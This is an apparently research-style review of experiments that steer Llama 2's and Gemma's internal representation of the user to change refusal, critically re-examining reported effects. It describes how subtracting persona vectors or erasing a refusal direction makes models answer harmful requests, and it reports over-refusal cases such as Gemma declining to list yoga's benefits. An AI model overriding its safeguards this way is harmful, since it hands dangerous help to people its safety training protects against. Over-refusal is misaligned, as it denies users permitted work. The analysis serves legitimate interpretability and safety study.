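# How steering a language model's representation of its user changes refusal

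## How a model represents its user, and how steering changes that representation

Whether a chat model answers a request can depend on who seems to be asking as well as on what they ask. The model infers from the conversation traits of its user such as age, level of schooling and perhaps motive. These traits make up the *user persona*, a term that Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, applied to traits such as selfishness and curiosity.

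Users can change the model's representation of them by describing themselves in the prompt, which gives the model a *stated claim* that it cannot verify. Researchers with access to the model's internals can change the representation directly, by leaving the prompt alone and editing the numbers that the model computes while reading it. This technique is called activation steering. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that steering changed refusal more than stated claims did in Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta. The two methods are hard to compare on equal terms, though, because of how steering works.

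### Activations and steering vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers (40 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2). Each layer adds an update to these numbers, based partly on information from earlier tokens. The model's *activations* are the numbers at a given token and layer. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into probabilities for the next token. It writes a reply by repeating this process one token at a time.

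No single number in the list need stand for "this user is an expert". Many researchers suppose instead that a trait corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. If the list gives the coordinates of a point in space, prompts from apparent experts should land, on average, further along the expertise direction than prompts from apparent beginners. To estimate the direction, a researcher collects pairs of prompts that show the trait and its opposite, records the activations *h* for each, and averages the differences:

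v = mean(h with trait − h without trait)

The result is a *steering vector*. To use it, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations on a new prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The *coefficient* α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push goes towards the trait or away from it.

In a toy model, each activation has only two numbers. One pair of prompts gives (3, 1) with expertise and (1, 2) without it, a difference of (2, −1). Another pair gives (4, 2) and (2, 1), a difference of (2, 1). The mean difference is v = (2, 0). The second number fell in one pair and rose in the other for reasons unrelated to expertise, so averaging cancelled those changes. If a new prompt produces h = (1, 3), adding v with α = 1 gives (3, 3), and the later layers continue from an activation typical of experts. Subtracting v, with α = −1, gives (−1, 3), which is further from expertise than either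 example without it.

Adding the same vector to a prompt that already read as an expert's, at (3, 3), would move it to (5, 3), beyond every example used to compute the vector. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the general criticism that this method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient alone does not determine where the model ends up.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed this procedure, *contrastive activation addition*, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. They averaged the differences in activations at the answer letter and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. Large coefficients made the text worse, so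 they restricted the range.

They also compared steering with a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One test measured refusal as the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the refusing option over 50 questions. The model scored 0.78 with neither intervention. An instruction to refuse raised the score to 0.95, while adding the vector raised it only to 0.86. Steering had the larger effect in the other direction, where an instruction not to refuse lowered the score to 0.74 and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56. These figures do not carry over to user personas, because both interventions concerned the model's own conduct and the vector had a fixed coefficient of 1 or −1. But they suggest that neither method is inherently stronger.

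### Refusal and the refusal direction

After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a model that declines inappropriate or unsupported requests instead of complying with everything. This training can go too far, and models then refuse benign requests that resemble harmful ones. Experimenters count refusals by searching for stock phrases of apology or by asking a second model to judge each reply. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a second model and counted a reply as a response if it began to answer or showed willingness to. The *response rate* is the share of test requests that get a response by such a measure, and a reply can count as a response without being useful.

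In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the averaging method to refusal. For each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, they took the difference between mean activations on harmful and on harmless instructions to get a single *refusal direction*. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Erasing the direction largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests.

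Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues identified families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusing, so a model may still represent a request as harmful when it answers it. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Typical values were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 produced much the same rise in refusals, for both harmful and benign requests, though the manner of refusing varied.

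Two further studies tie different manners of refusal to separate components. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds different directions for refusing from lack of knowledge and refusing for safety, and links them to the reasons models give. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), steering Gemma 2 9B along one component made it call learning Spanish potentially dangerous, while steering it along another made it say that a language model cannot learn languages. The effects were small, appearing on 8 and 7 of 50 harmless questions, respectively.

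The finding that a single direction controls refusal has held up best for the kind of refusal Arditi and colleagues first studied. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, report that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general contexts, such as those of a model instructed to decline everything. Experiments on user personas mostly use harmful requests, so the single-direction account is the relevant one for them. However, Zhao's result suggests that a belief about the user could act in two places, on the assessment of harm or on the refusal that follows it.

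### User persona, assistant persona and requests to comply

A prompt can describe the user, describe the model, or tell the model what to do, and all three can alter refusal. "I am motivated by the pursuit of knowledge" describes the user. An instruction to play a pirate sets the *assistant persona*, the character that the model takes on when it answers. "Please answer the question" is a request to comply. Ghandeharioun and colleagues distinguished these partly by grammatical person. They wrote the user-persona statements in the first person, as if the user were speaking, and addressed the model as "you" in the statements that encouraged or discouraged refusal. They built steering vectors from both sets, and the vectors from the refusal statements changed refusal less than those from the most effective user personas.

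The assistant persona needs monitoring in these experiments because a vector meant to change the model's belief about its user could also shift the persona. That shift could change refusal even if the belief about the user had no effect. The persona has its own position in the activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped the activations of three open models playing many roles and looked for the main axis along which the roles differed. The default assistant was 3% of the range from one end of that axis, and between 27% and 50% from the nearest end of each of the next nine axes. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes role-play characters as gradually diverging from the assistant across the layers, by adding an immersive state and content specific to the character. The persona also affects refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B's own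 persona towards a compliant one removed nearly all its refusals.

### Evidence that models hold a picture of the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 role-play conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of their inputs, on the activations of Llama 2 13B. The probes identified the attribute with 94% to 98% accuracy. A dashboard beside the chat window displayed the probes' readings and let people correct them.

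Chen and colleagues made the corrections by steering, moving the model's activations along a probe's weights. To test the edits, they posed 30 questions per attribute and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the edited attribute, which it did correctly at least 93% of the time. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered direct and connecting flights, but after an edit towards low socioeconomic status it answered that no direct flights existed.

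The readings are weaker evidence than the edits. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the wording of the same conversations, without access to any model's activations, and reached 92% to 98% accuracy. The role-played users had written their attributes into the text, so an accurate probe might detect little more than vocabulary. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. This objection doesn't apply to the edits, which changed the answers while the user's words stayed the same.

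A probe that reads a trait more accurately does not always steer it better. Chen and colleagues trained one set of probes for reading and another at the end of the user's message. The reading probes were more accurate, but the others steered better. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines the intent behind a user's message. The activations contained that intent, but steering with the averaged difference in activations failed, while steering with a classifier's weights at a later layer worked. A failed attempt with contrastive activation addition is therefore poor evidence that a trait has no effect on a model.

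Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained for reading and steering together. They defined a model's belief as the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice answers about its user, whether or not those answers are true. They then compressed the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers, chosen so that a copy of the model given the numbers but not the conversation would give the same answers. Steering with these numbers flipped 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the target attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering. Some of that lead was to be expected because the training used the same kind of questions. Steering with the numbers also flipped 37% of answers about attributes it was not meant to change.

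### What a fair comparison needs

A stated claim and a steering vector should concern the same trait. Ghandeharioun and colleagues drew both from the same statements, about 100 for each persona. They placed the statements before the request in one condition and turned them into contrastive pairs for the steering vector in the other. A model may still represent a trait differently when the user states it than when the model infers it. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts with explicit self-descriptions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts and no more than 0.43 on natural conversations.

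Matching the strength of steering to that of a stated claim is harder, because a sentence has no coefficient to adjust. If a researcher tries many layers and coefficients but only one wording of the claim, comparing the best steering result with that wording favours steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) shows how much such choices matter. On traits of the assistant persona, one steering method beat prompting in all three models, while a simpler method that applied a constant push beat prompting in two. One remedy would be to adjust the coefficient until steering changes the model's belief about the user as much as the stated claim does, and then compare refusals.

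A steering experiment should also include a *control vector*, a random or irrelevant vector of the same size as the steering vector, because any change to a model's activations may alter its answers. Holmov and colleagues found that random vectors flipped 27% of Qwen3 8B's answers about the user. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used an irrelevant persona as their control, someone who prefers coffee to tea.

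Finally, researchers need to check that the model's belief about its user changed, by asking the model or by reading its activations after the edit, because refusal can change even when the belief doesn't. In the toy model, the expertise vector was (2, 0). If the refusal direction were (1, 1), the two would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, and adding "expertise" would push the model towards refusing regardless of what it believed about the user. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns of this overlap, citing work in which vectors for quite different properties changed how often attempts to bypass refusals succeeded. A vector that changes refusal but not the belief has acted through some route like this. Even if both change, the vector may have changed them separately, so the check is necessary but not sufficient.

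## Eight user characters in Llama 2: stated claims against steering

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared stated claims about the user with steering on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta released that model in 2023 and far stronger ones have since replaced it, so the response rates below describe an outdated model. The experiment's design still matters because anyone who repeats the comparison faces the same choices. The paper's conclusion that steering is "significantly more effective at bypassing safety filters" than prompting is also broader than its results support.

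### Personas, vectors and requests

Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose eight characters that a user might have. Four were pro-social: curious, altruistic, power-avoidant and law-abiding. The other four were their anti-social opposites: close-minded, selfish, power-seeking and unlawful. As a control, they used a coffee drinker, whose preference should not affect whether a request is acceptable. They also tried personas defined by religion, ethnicity, gender, politics and attitude to AI.

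A large model from Google's PaLM family wrote the hundred or so statements for each persona, such as "I value intellectual integrity." The researchers fed its earlier sentences back to it to discourage repetition and removed duplicates by hand. The stated claim was the whole list, placed in front of the request, so a user who claimed to be curious said so in about a hundred different ways before asking their question.

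The steering vectors came from the same sentences. The PaLM model turned each sentence into a yes-or-no question that users might ask about themselves, for example "Do I look for evidence to support my beliefs?", with yes and no as lettered options. Each contrastive pair contained the same question twice, followed once by the letter for yes and once by the letter for no. The researchers assigned the letters at random so that any difference between the letters "A" and "B" themselves would cancel out. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector at every position in one layer.

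The requests came from AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions. Llama 2 refused these in their original wording, so a persona could not have lowered the response rate. The researchers therefore had PaLM rewrite them to sound less suspicious while still seeking the same information, and held out 100 for testing. About 28% concerned theft, fraud or other people's personal information, 20% hate speech, violence or harassment, 19% cyber-attacks, and 6% conspiracy theories or misinformation, while 18% fell into a mixed category. The remaining 9% had become harmless in the rewriting, but the researchers kept them to see whether an intervention also affected ordinary requests.

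With no claim and no steering, Llama 2 answered 39% of the 100 requests. That baseline left room for movement both ways.

### The automatic rater

The PaLM model was also the automatic rater, which classified each reply as a response or not. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared it with human raters using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.415 among the human raters and 0.378 with the automatic rater included. They concluded that the automatic rater was an imperfect but reasonable substitute for a human.

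That seems fair, though the standard is low. If half of the replies were harmful, an α of 0.415 would mean that two people disagreed on about 29% of the replies. Three people rated each reply, so half of the rater pairs in the enlarged pool consisted of two humans. The machine's own agreement with people was therefore probably nearer 0.34.

The human ratings also came from a different part of the project, in which the researchers made a model write its replies from an intermediate layer, skipping the later layers. They report no comparison between the automatic rater and human raters on steered replies. People could mark a reply as "not informative", and the researchers dropped those replies, but the automatic rater could answer only yes or no, even when a reply was garbled. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a later study of the assistant persona, avoids this problem by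 counting degenerate text separately.

Random mistakes by the rater would mostly shrink the differences between conditions. If it got 15% of replies wrong in every condition, a true gap of 20 points would show up as 14. Mistakes that depend on the condition are more worrying because they could create a gap where none exists. For example, steering might make replies open agreeably and then offer nothing, which the rater could mistake for compliance.

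### Response rates

The table gives the percentage of the 100 requests that Llama 2 answered in each condition. The baseline was 39%.

| User persona | Stated claim | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46 | 39 | 34 |
| Altruistic | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Power-avoidant | 39 | 41 | 35 |
| Law-abiding | 35 | 38 | 34 |
| Close-minded | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Selfish | 27 | 23 | 53 |
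| Power-seeking | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| Unlawful | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Prefers coffee (control) | 42 | 45 | 40 |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues single out subtracting the selfish vector, which they credit with a 35% gain in the response rate. That is a relative increase, as the rate rose from 39% to 53%. The absolute increase is about 14 percentage points, or 14 more requests answered on this test.

Averaged over the eight characters, stated claims changed the response rate more than steering did, although the paper describes the effects of steering as larger. Ignoring direction, the average change was about 9 points for a stated claim, 5.5 for adding the vector and about 6 for subtracting it. Much of the difference comes from the unlawful claim, which cut the response rate by 26 points. Without that persona, the averages are close, at about 7, 5 and 6 points.

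Steering raised the response rate more than stated claims did, but only by subtracting the anti-social vectors, which brought it to between 42% and 53%. Adding the pro-social vectors, a seemingly similar edit, left it between 38% and 41%. The altruistic vector had no measurable effect whether added or subtracted.

The successful edit, subtracting the selfish vector, has no matching stated claim in the experiment. If adding the vector matches "I am selfish", then subtracting it matches "I am not selfish", and the researchers did not test sentences like that. Such denials might have had no effect, or they might have aroused suspicion and increased refusal. For the four pro-social traits tested both ways, the average response rates were nearly equal, at 39.5% for claims and 39% for added vectors. Claiming curiosity raised the rate to 46%, while steering towards curiosity left it at 39%.

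Both methods increased refusal for the anti-social traits, lowering the average response rate to 23.5% with the claims and 29% with the added vectors. The claim had a larger effect than the vector for three of the four traits, but the difference was clear only for the unlawful persona, where the response rate was 13% with the claim and 32% with the vector. For close-mindedness and power-seeking, the difference was only 3 or 4 points. For selfishness, the vector had the larger effect, with a response rate of 23% against 27% for the claim.

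Subtracting an antisocial persona's vector does not necessarily have the same effect as adding a pro-social one. Subtracting the unlawful vector gave a response rate of 48%, while adding the law-abiding vector gave 38%, although Ghandeharioun and colleagues' conference slides label the subtraction a "lawful persona". The researchers noticed this difference and suggested that language models may represent opposites unequally.

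On the project page that accompanies the paper, Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that the model is more willing to answer a user it deems altruistic than one it deems selfish. With the added vectors, the model answered 38% of the time for the altruistic user and 23% for the selfish one. But it answered the altruistic user no more often than a user with no persona, so the whole gap comes from extra refusals for the selfish user.

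### Sampling error and the choice of layer

A test of 100 requests gives imprecise rates. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* requests is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 4.9 points for the baseline and 5.0 for the subtracted selfish vector. If the two rates came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be

√(4.9² + 5.0²) ≈ 7 points

The 14-point gain is therefore about two standard errors, which is around the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The rise to 46% after the curious claim, which the paper calls significant, is one standard error, as is the 7-point advantage of stated over steered curiosity.

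But Llama 2 faced the same 100 requests in every condition, so the samples were paired rather than separate, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many requests switched in each direction. If 14 refusals became answers and no answers became refusals, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tries. If 34 refusals became answers and 20 answers became refusals, the net gain would still be 14, but it would be slightly less than two standard errors from zero. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report only the totals, and the significance tests they report concern how much each request's outcome varied from layer to layer.

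The selfish result is also the strongest of many. The eight characters alone give 16 steering conditions, and in 16 independent comparisons, about one would be expected to reach two standard errors by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than that single result, because all four anti-social vectors lowered the response rate when added and raised it when subtracted. Adding and subtracting the selfish vector gave response rates 30 points apart, more than four standard errors, which is strong evidence that it affects refusal. The unlawful claim still produced the largest single departure from the baseline, also more than four standard errors.

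Adding the coffee vector, a control, raised the response rate by 6 points to 45%, a larger increase than any pro-social vector produced. Only anti-social vectors had larger effects. Subtracting the selfish vector gave 53%, which is 8 points above the rate with the coffee vector added, hardly more than one standard error. Arguably, the proper control for a subtraction is another subtraction. Subtracting the coffee vector gave 40%, which widens the difference to 13 points. Since the control used only one irrelevant vector, added and subtracted, it is hard to say how large a shift an arbitrary vector would normally cause.

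The choice of layer probably also made steering look more effective than it was. The researchers tried every second layer from the fifth onwards and selected the one with the highest response rate across their experiments, about a third of the way through the model. They don't mention using a separate set of requests to choose it. The highest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate, and here the bias is towards more answers, which is the effect steering is supposed to have. For the stated claims, the researchers did no such search and used only one list of sentences per persona.

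The problem is less serious because the researchers used the same layer for all personas, so they did not tune it to selfishness in particular. They also point out that earlier work by other groups, including Panickssery and colleagues, had found this layer effective in the same model for other behaviours. I expect a rerun on fresh requests would still show a gain, but a smaller one.

### Harmful and harmless requests

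Ghandeharioun and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that steering is more precise than stated claims. They looked separately at the requests that rewriting had made harmless. Llama 2 answered all of these at baseline and nearly always answered them under steering, but it refused some after the stated claims. The researchers take this as a sign that steering vectors act selectively on harmful requests, while claims cause refusals whether or not a request is harmful, and that the model treats people who advertise their own goodness as suspect.

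The contrast is sharpest for the unlawful persona. Llama 2 answered only about 30% of the harmless requests after a hundred sentences about breaking the law, but it answered all of them when the unlawful vector was added. So part of the claim's large effect was indiscriminate. By a rough count, the claim made Llama 2 answer 6 fewer harmless requests and 20 fewer harmful ones.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere because there were only about nine harmless requests, so each one is worth 11 percentage points. The curious claim did not reduce the number answered, the altruistic and law-abiding claims each reduced it by about one, and the power-avoidant claim reduced it by about two. These differences are too small to establish that professing benevolence makes the model refuse more. Selfishness is an exception to the general finding, because the claim and the added vector both reduced answers to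 harmless requests to about 70%. The selfishness vector increased refusal more than the vectors for the other seven characters, and it was no more selective than the claim.

Llama 2 also already answered every harmless request, so the subtracted vectors could not have raised that rate. A vector that made the model more willing to answer any request would have produced the same figures as one that acted only on harmful requests. The comparison therefore tests whether edits that increase refusal are selective, but provides little evidence about the edits that gave steering its advantage.

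Some of the rewritten requests are mild. One asks for a blog post on the benefits of a restrictive diet and exercise regimen, and another asks how to sell products similar to popular brands without infringing trademarks. Llama 2 refused to write the diet post after the selfish claim and when the researchers added the selfish vector, but wrote it when they subtracted the vector. Many people would consider the post the better reply. To the extent that the additional requests Llama 2 answered after the subtraction were like these, subtracting the vector reduced the model's known over-refusal and did not defeat a safeguard that anyone would want.

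It is uncertain how much of the gain over-refusal explains, because the paper does not list which requests changed. It does give response rates by category. On the conspiracy and misinformation requests, subtracting either the selfish or the unlawful vector raised the rate from about 0.2 to 0.8. With about six such requests, that is four more answers, a sizeable share of the 14. The printed examples from this category include requests for deliberately false content, so over-refusal cannot explain the whole gain.

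The same breakdown covers some of the demographic and political personas. Subtracting the vector for a Donald Trump supporter raised the response rate on harmful requests to about 0.5, as high as subtracting the selfish vector did. Adding the Trump supporter vector lowered the rate to about 0.2. Ghandeharioun and colleagues regard dependence on the user's attributes as a fault because the danger of a request does not depend on who makes it. One could dispute this for an openly unlawful user, whose intentions affect what they will do with an answer, but it is much harder to dispute for political allegiance.

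### Claims a hundred sentences long

The stated claims are so long that they are a poor guide to what people can achieve by describing themselves. At ten words a sentence, a list of 100 statements puts about a thousand words before a request of perhaps twenty or thirty, and people don't normally introduce themselves at that length. The repetition might strengthen a claim, or it might make the prompt look like an attempt at manipulation, or the model might respond to the list instead of the request.

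In the coffee control, a hundred sentences about preferring coffee left the response rate at 42%, slightly above the baseline, so length alone does not make Llama 2 refuse. But length could still combine with the content. After the list of sentences describing a man, the response rate fell to about 10% for both harmful and harmless requests. This list reduced responses to harmless requests more than the unlawful claim did, even though being a man has no hostile meaning. Claims of caring about AI and of being against it also reduced the overall response rate, but by less, to 30% and 25% respectively.

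These results suggest that some of the refusals were reactions to an odd prompt. They don't fit an account in which the model only infers from the sentences whether the user is good or bad and responds accordingly. Testing a single sentence of self-description, or a dozen different lists for the same persona, would have helped to separate the two effects. Each persona has only one list, so the variation between lists for the same trait is unknown.

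A long list of questions makes the prompt stranger, but the vectors, which came from the same sentences, don't have this problem. Averaging over a hundred questions produces a single direction of about the same size as averaging over fifty or five hundred would, and using more questions makes it less noisy. Using the same sentences for both methods therefore controls for content, but it doesn't make the two interventions equally natural.

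### Steering refusal directly

Changing the user persona seems a roundabout way to change refusal. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested more direct ways, using the same procedure. They used PaLM to generate 100 sentences telling Llama 2 that it would refuse, such as "You do not see it fit to respond", and 100 telling it to comply, which they call fulfilment. They used these sentences both as text before the request and to build steering vectors.

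| Target | Text in the prompt | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 25 | 32 | 42 |
| Fulfilment | 38 | 39 | 33 |

Telling the model to refuse lowered the response rate from 39% to 25%. Telling it to comply had no effect, which the researchers describe as the intended behaviour of a model with safety training. Subtracting the refusal vector raised the rate to 42%, a gain of 3 points, which they report in relative terms as 7.7%. Subtracting the selfish vector raised it by 14 points.

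From this they conclude that manipulating the user persona is more effective than "certain more direct attempts to control model refusal". The qualifier "certain" is important because their refusal vector was weak. It did no better than the irrelevant coffee vector, which reached 45% when added. Arditi and colleagues largely stopped models from refusing by erasing their own refusal direction, so the comparison doesn't show that steering the user persona works better than refusal steering in general.

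The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. In the paper's example, the statement "You do not see it fit to respond" becomes the question "Do you see it fit to respond?", which drops the negation, so a yes now expresses willingness. If many questions lost their negation this way, the refusal vector would have averaged differences with opposite meanings, cancelling much of the signal it was meant to capture. The paper does not report how often this happened. The researchers point to an earlier finding by Panickssery and colleagues that steering influenced refusal less than it did other behaviours, such as hallucination.

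### The check on Gemma 7B

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the steering on Gemma 7B, a smaller open model from Google, and present the results as preliminary evidence that the phenomenon generalises. They used a looser measure of success, steering at every second layer in turn and counting a request as answered if the model responded at any of these layers. The table orders the vectors by the difference between the results of adding and subtracting them.

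| Vector | Added (%) | Subtracted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 82 | 58 | +24 |
| Power-seeking | 79 | 58 | +21 |
| Prefers coffee (control) | 78 | 58 | +20 |
| Pro-AI | 81 | 63 | +18 |
| Altruistic | 81 | 64 | +17 |
| Anti-AI | 79 | 62 | +17 |
| Power-avoidant | 66 | 54 | +12 |
| Law-abiding | 64 | 54 | +10 |
| Unlawful | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Selfish | 59 | 61 | −2 |
| Fulfilment | 63 | 68 | −5 |
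| Refusal | 64 | 73 | −9 |
| Close-minded | 55 | 71 | −16 |

Counting a request as answered if steering works at any layer can inflate the rates considerably. If a request had an independent 5% chance of being answered at each of 12 layers, it would have a 46% chance of counting as answered. In Llama 2, this method raised the rates for persona vectors by only 4% on average over those at the best layer, because the requests answered at different layers overlapped. Without the rates for single layers, it is unclear whether they also overlapped in Gemma.

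The coffee vector is the main difficulty. Adding it produced a response rate of 78% and subtracting it 58%. Only the curious and power-seeking vectors produced a larger difference. A preference for coffee should not matter to Gemma's judgement of a request, so the 20-point gap shows how much a vector made this way can change the response rate without any relevant meaning. The researchers acknowledge the coffee result as an exception, along with the power-seeking vector, which raised the response rate when they expected it to lower it. The fulfilment vector also had the opposite of the expected effect, and the selfish vector, the strongest in Llama 2, made almost no difference.

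Opposite traits often had similar effects. For both the vector for users who favour AI and the vector for users who oppose it, the response rate was 17 or 18 points higher when the vector was added than when it was subtracted. The power-seeking and power-avoidant vectors also had effects in the same direction as each other. All of these vectors were built from a yes and a no, so each may carry a general push towards agreement in addition to whatever it encodes about the user.

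On that assumption, the coffee vector can serve as a baseline, and the results look more orderly. Relative to its 20-point shift, the curious and altruistic vectors made little difference, while the unlawful, selfish and close-minded vectors increased refusal by 20 to 36 points. This resembles Llama 2, where the anti-social vectors also accounted for most of the effect, though the power-seeking vector still does not fit the pattern. The interpretation is speculative because it assumes that one irrelevant vector is typical and that the two kinds of effect add together.

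The Gemma results cannot show that steering outperforms stated claims in a second model, because the table has no results for stated claims. It also has no baseline, so the 58% answer rate could be higher or lower than Gemma's rate without steering.

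## What steering changed inside Llama 2

Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that subtracting the selfish vector made Llama 2 answer more requests because it gave the model a more favorable view of its user, which led it to interpret requests more charitably. Response rates alone can't show this, so they also asked the model about its user, had it put its own activations into words, and compared the directions of the steering vectors. They also found that unsafe content can persist in a model's earlier layers even when its reply is a refusal.

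### Asking the model about its user

The researchers first checked that the vectors changed the model's representation of the user. In the test conversation, the user had said only "Hi", and a system prompt told Llama 2 to be truthful even if the user would not like it. The researchers began the model's reply with "The statement that you exhibit [persona] characteristics is", with the trait filled in, and compared its scores for "true" and "false" as the next word.

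These scores are *logits*, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two words, and the researchers measured how much steering changed it:

[logit with steering("true") − logit("true")] − [logit with steering("false") − logit("false")]

A result of 2 means steering multiplied the odds of "true" against "false" by e², or about 7. Adding a vector generally raised the model's odds that the user had the trait, and subtracting it lowered them. The check covered several demographic and political personas and seven of the eight characters (all but close-mindedness).

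The vectors affected what the model would say about its user. But the measure only shows how much the odds changed, not what the model ended up believing. If the odds that the user was selfish started at 1 to 1,000, multiplying them by 7 would leave the model almost certain that the user was not selfish.

A bigger problem is that the vectors come from yes-or-no questions. Answering "true" is a form of agreement, so a vector that only made the model more likely to agree would pass this check for every persona. An easy control would be to add the selfish vector and ask whether the user is curious or prefers coffee. The paper reports each vector's effect only on its own trait, and the check does not include the coffee vector.

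Steering might change the model's belief about the user less when the prompt is a harmful request than when it is a greeting, because a harmful request is itself evidence about the user. The researchers also did not run the check with the stated claims, so it doesn't show whether claims and steering changed the model's belief by similar amounts.

### Putting an activation into words

To learn more about what the model took its user to want, the researchers used a technique that Ghandeharioun and other colleagues had introduced in *Patchscopes* (2024). The technique takes an activation from one prompt, called the source, and inserts it into another, called the target, written to get the model to describe that activation. The inserted activation works like part of the prompt. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) explains that if the activation encodes a coherent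 concept, the model may describe that concept.

For the selfish vector, the procedure went as follows:

1. Llama 2 read a source prompt, such as "They are likely to", while the researchers added or subtracted the vector at every token in layer 13.
2. They copied the activation at the prompt's last token from that same layer.
3. They wrote a target prompt in which the user's message was five placeholder tokens and the model's reply had already begun with "Sure, I will repeat what they are likely to do:".
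4. While Llama 2 processed the target prompt, they replaced the activations at all five placeholders, in layer 3, with the copied one.
5. The model continued the reply, and they took the continuation as its description of the copied activation.

The use of five placeholders follows an earlier method called SelfIE. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out that repeating the placeholder adds no information, since all five positions hold the same activation.

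When the researchers added the selfish vector or subtracted the altruistic one, the continuations often suggested bad intentions, for example that "they" would try to sell something or ask for personal information. When they subtracted the selfish vector or added the altruistic one, the continuations mentioned permission, consent and confidentiality.

The researchers then used requests from their test set as source prompts and started the model's reply with a promise to explain the motivation for the request. With the selfish vector subtracted, Llama 2 gave innocent motives. It said a user who had asked for misinformation wanted a thought experiment that would make readers think critically. It said another user, who had asked how to sell products resembling popular brands, wanted to respect other people's intellectual property.

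To put a number on this, they used the target text "The user's motives for asking this question are" and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. The score for a steering condition *t* is

(pₜ(good) − pₜ(bad)) / (pₜ(good) + pₜ(bad)) − (p(good) − p(bad)) / (p(good) + p(bad))

where the second fraction uses the probabilities without steering. Each fraction runs from −1, if "bad" has all the probability that the two words share, to 1, if "good" has all of it. Suppose that each word has a probability of 0.03 without steering, which makes the second fraction 0. If steering raises "good" to 0.06 and lowers "bad" to 0.02, the first fraction is 0.04/0.08, and the score is 0.5.

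Llama 2 favoured "good" more when the researchers subtracted the selfish vector than when they added it. Comparing the two words' ranks among all possible next words gave the same result. The score ignores every other word, so a high score does not mean that the model was likely to call the motives good. For example, probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 would also produce a first fraction of 0.5.

### Does the method only read back the vector?

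These descriptions might reflect the vector that the researchers put in, and not any belief that Llama 2 formed as a result. The details of the procedure make this objection hard to dismiss. The researchers steered and copied in the same layer, so no later layer had processed the edit when they made the copy. What they moved into the target prompt was simply

h + v or h − v

where *h* is the activation that the source prompt would have produced without steering and *v* is the selfish vector. Since *h* was the same in both cases, any systematic difference between the two descriptions came from the sign of *v*. The model may just have put into words the contrast between selfish and unselfish answers from which the researchers built the vector.

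Other work suggests that models can do this. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports that a different verbalising method identified the concepts behind steering vectors, including vectors for 119 persona behaviours, without having been trained on steering vectors. The objection may apply only partly to the "good" and "bad" scores, because the researchers computed these across layers, and an activation copied from a layer after the edit would include some of the model's own processing of the edit.

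A description can also come from the text of the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested Patchscopes on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% correctly through Patchscopes and 64% correctly when it read the text. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from a single activation. Answers based on the reconstructions were about as accurate as Patchscopes on three of the six tasks. So an accurate description may contain nothing that wasn't already in the prompt. This is a reason to doubt any single description from Llama 2, but it doesn't explain the contrast between adding and subtracting the vector, because the request was the same in both conditions.

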